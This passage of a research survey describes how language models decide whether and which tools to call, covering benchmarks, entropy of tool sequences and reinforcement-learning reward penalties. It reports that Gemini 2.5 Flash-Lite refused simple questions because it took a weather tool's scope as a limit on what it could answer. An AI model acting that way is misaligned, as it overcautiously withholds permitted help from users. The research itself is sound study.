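Gemini called the tool equally often on simple and complex problems, and Claude called it more often on the simple ones. The tool helped both models a great deal on complex problems, so calling it often was reasonable, though indiscriminate. Some of the changes in performance with the tool are due to chance. A model's luck without the tool helped determine which problems counted as simple, so it would tend to do worse the next time on any problem where it had been lucky.

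To measure a model's knowledge more finely, Zeng and colleagues had it answer each problem 1,024 times without tools. When tools were available, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had got right more than 90% of the time without them, and made no calls on some problems it had almost always got wrong. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know, which they call an "epistemic illusion". Cheng and colleagues' probes suggest a different explanation for some of these errors: the model contains information about what it knows, but that information doesn't affect whether it calls a tool. Both explanations are consistent with the call counts.

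Researchers can avoid having to define when a task needs a tool by offering the model only irrelevant tools. Any call is then a mistake, whatever the model can do unaided. Zeng and colleagues ran this test using a standard tool-calling benchmark. The strongest models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for open models.

An irrelevant tool can also lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't use it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool available, and 63.5% when they had a tool from the same subject area that couldn't answer the question.

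The worst affected model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. But it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so a test that counted only unnecessary calls would have rated it highly. Without a tool, it could name an anemometer, for example, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

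Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected, so the problem isn't inevitable. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%. Across the models, the instruction also caused some failures to call the tool when it was needed.

### How regular a free model's tool calls are

A model that chooses freely might still end up following much the same order every time. Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, tested this with a ReAct loop in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. They recorded 6,014 tool calls over 322 runs and measured how hard it was to predict the next tool, using entropy:

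H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the probability of each tool. An entropy of H bits means that the next tool is as uncertain as a choice among 2^H equally likely ones. If every run followed the same fixed sequence, someone who knew the sequence and the current step would face an entropy of zero.

| What the predictor knows | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely tools |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model uses each tool | 3.50 bits | 11.3 |
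| The last tool as well | 2.52 bits | 5.7 |
| The last two tools | 1.93 bits | 3.8 |

Some steps were close to automatic. For example, the model looked around after 88.7% of its moves to a new place. But even when the last two tools were known, the next one was typically as uncertain as a choice among almost four equally likely options. The true figure may be higher, because the 6,014 calls are spread over hundreds of possible pairs of tools, and when a pair occurs only once or twice, the tool that follows it looks more predictable than it is.

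Jia and Li found similar regularity in ToolBench, a much larger collection of tool-use records. With 1,595 tools, knowing the previous tool left 3.62 bits of uncertainty about the next, compared with 10.64 bits for a random choice. This comparison overstates how much the previous tool matters, because some tools are more popular overall.

They then used the regularity to save money. Their system predicts the next tool from past runs, fills in the arguments where it can, and calls the model only when its confidence in the prediction is low. It can skip the model on at most 30% of steps, and never twice in a row. In ScienceWorld, this cut model requests per task from 23.3 to 17.8. The share of each task completed barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.708, so the model's judgement evidently added little at many of the skipped steps.

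In other cases it did matter. In a simulation of household chores, the system had learned that an agent usually opens a container after walking up to it, so when the agent reached a sink, the system tried to open the sink.

A model that chooses its own tools therefore often calls them in a regular order, but seldom in a nearly fixed one. The task itself can also make the order regular. In the parcel shop, a model would almost always look up the customer's order before tracking the parcel, because it needs the tracking number. Jia and Li's entropy figures reflect which tools ran but not what the tools returned, so they can't show whether a different result would have led to a different call. Testing that requires an experiment that changes one result and holds everything else constant.

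### Training a model to choose

According to *MATCH* (2026), early methods taught tool use mainly through prompts or by training a model to imitate records of tool use, and models trained this way coped poorly with unfamiliar tools. The best-known early method is Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues introduced in 2023. It had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on that text. Toolformer therefore selected its training examples by a rough measure of whether each call had helped.

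Many newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If only the final answer counts, an unnecessary call costs nothing. Zeng and colleagues express the point as a condition. Calling a tool is worthwhile if

p₁ − p₀ > λ(C₁ − C₀) / R

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a right answer with and without the tool, C₁ and C₀ are the costs, R is the reward for a right answer and λ is how much weight the training gives to cost. When λ is zero, any improvement justifies a call, even one chance in ten thousand. Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in this way, and its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

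They then changed the reward. A wrong answer scores −1, and a right answer with *n* calls scores

1 − 0.05n

with at most 16 calls. A right answer after 16 calls still scores 0.2, so the model never does better by giving up. With a single call, the expected reward is 1.95p₁ − 1, against 2p₀ − 1 without it. If the tool makes a right answer certain, calling it pays whenever the model would be right less than 97.5% of the time unaided.

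The training algorithm doesn't use these scores directly. It compares attempts at the same problem by calculating an advantage for each:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four attempts all reach the right answer:

| Calls | Reward for the answer alone | Reward with the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.63 |
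| 6 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.63 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.6 | −1.26 |

When the score depends only on the answer, all four attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, training makes the attempts with few calls more likely. Zeng and colleagues generated 32 attempts per problem, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds with few calls.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in per cent, were:

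| Test | Accuracy, answer only | Calls | Accuracy, with penalty | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 2.2 | 92.4 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 4.5 | 35.8 | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 24.2 | 2.5 |

Tool calls fell by two-thirds on average, while average accuracy fell by about one point. The largest proportional cut was on the easy problems in GSM8K, which suggests that the model became more selective and didn't just call the tool less often. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a four-point drop on one set is weak evidence of harm. All the tests involved mathematics and a code tool, so the same penalty might not suit search.

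Zeng and colleagues' other remedy is to train the model on pairs of its own attempts, one with few tool calls and one with many, so that it learns to prefer the one with few. This reduced calls by 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model and by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B, and accuracy rose slightly in both.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to call tools for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from a code tool. In one version, they put a tag that looked like a web index entry in front of every factual question. The tag had no bearing on whether a question needed a search. When they then put the tag in front of GSM8K mathematics problems, the model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it.

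Tags that suggested programming had no comparable effect on the model's use of the code tool. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model learned to answer the factual questions during training but made little progress on the mathematics. In these experiments, the model formed a misleading habit only with a tool it had learned to use well.

They largely removed the habit by having another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Searches on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Unlike a flat penalty on every call, this one doesn't penalize useful calls. But the judge decides whether a *competent* model would need the tool, which is the kind of general label that Cheng and colleagues wanted to replace, so a weak model might lose reward for using a calculator it needs.

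Other methods adjust the reward to the task. *ToolVision* (2026) describes running a model with and without tools before training, then rewarding successful tool use only on questions where the tools made a difference. The method in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) permits more calls on harder tasks and gives full marks for making no call when none is appropriate.

A model can make fewer mistakes with tools without making better choices. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that one model's calls did less harm mainly because it had almost stopped making them. A model can also improve while making more calls. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training raised the average from less than one call per attempt to about one, and the model became more accurate on a number puzzle.

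Most of this training concerns whether to call a tool, which is a separate problem from choosing the right one. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) reports that training cut repeated calls in an image-reading model from 13.5% to 1.0%, but picking the wrong tool remained the most common failure.

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to choose from more than 1,000 tools. Their system, *AutoTool*, shares only its name with Jia and Li's. The model writes why it needs a tool, then produces a list of numbers, and software favours the tools whose descriptions are represented by the most similar numbers. A developer can therefore add a new tool without retraining the model to write the tool's name. Zou and colleagues report average gains of 4.5% to 7.7% in four areas, including search and programming.

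### Bad choices and constant ones

Even a model with such poor judgement is choosing its tools on the strict view, which requires only that the model's output make the next call depend on the request or on earlier results. A call can depend on the request without depending on need. Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator for 31% of the problems where it didn't need it and 25% of those where it did. Cheng and colleagues had turned off random variation in its output, so something about the problems must have determined which ones led to a call. The fixed parcel workflow, by contrast, makes exactly the right three calls for order 5820, but the model doesn't choose any of them.

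The model that searched when a request contained a meaningless tag is harder to classify. Adding the tag changed the call, so the model was literally responding to what it observed. If *only* irrelevant details could change its calls, it would be misleading to say the model chose its tools, because the task would play no part. But the task did affect the calls of Yang and colleagues' model, which almost never searched on mathematics problems without the tag.

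A model that makes the same call whatever it observes is not choosing whether to make that call. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for successful tool use raised the share of attempts with at least one call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only marginally. After that training, the model no longer chose whether to use a tool on those tasks. It could still choose the arguments and whether to make another call, so it had lost one of the five decisions but not necessarily the others.

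A model that behaves the same way on every question in one test may behave differently in another. Llama 3.2 3B searched for every entity in Wu and colleagues' test but for only 20% of the TruthfulQA questions in Cheng and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions and different harnesses, and either could explain the change.

A model that always looks up an order before tracking a parcel may be doing so because every request it gets requires the lookup. To find out whether the model is choosing its tools, a tester has to include requests that don't need the usual call. For example, if a customer's message already contains the tracking number and only asks where the parcel is, a model that is choosing can skip the lookup and query the carrier directly.
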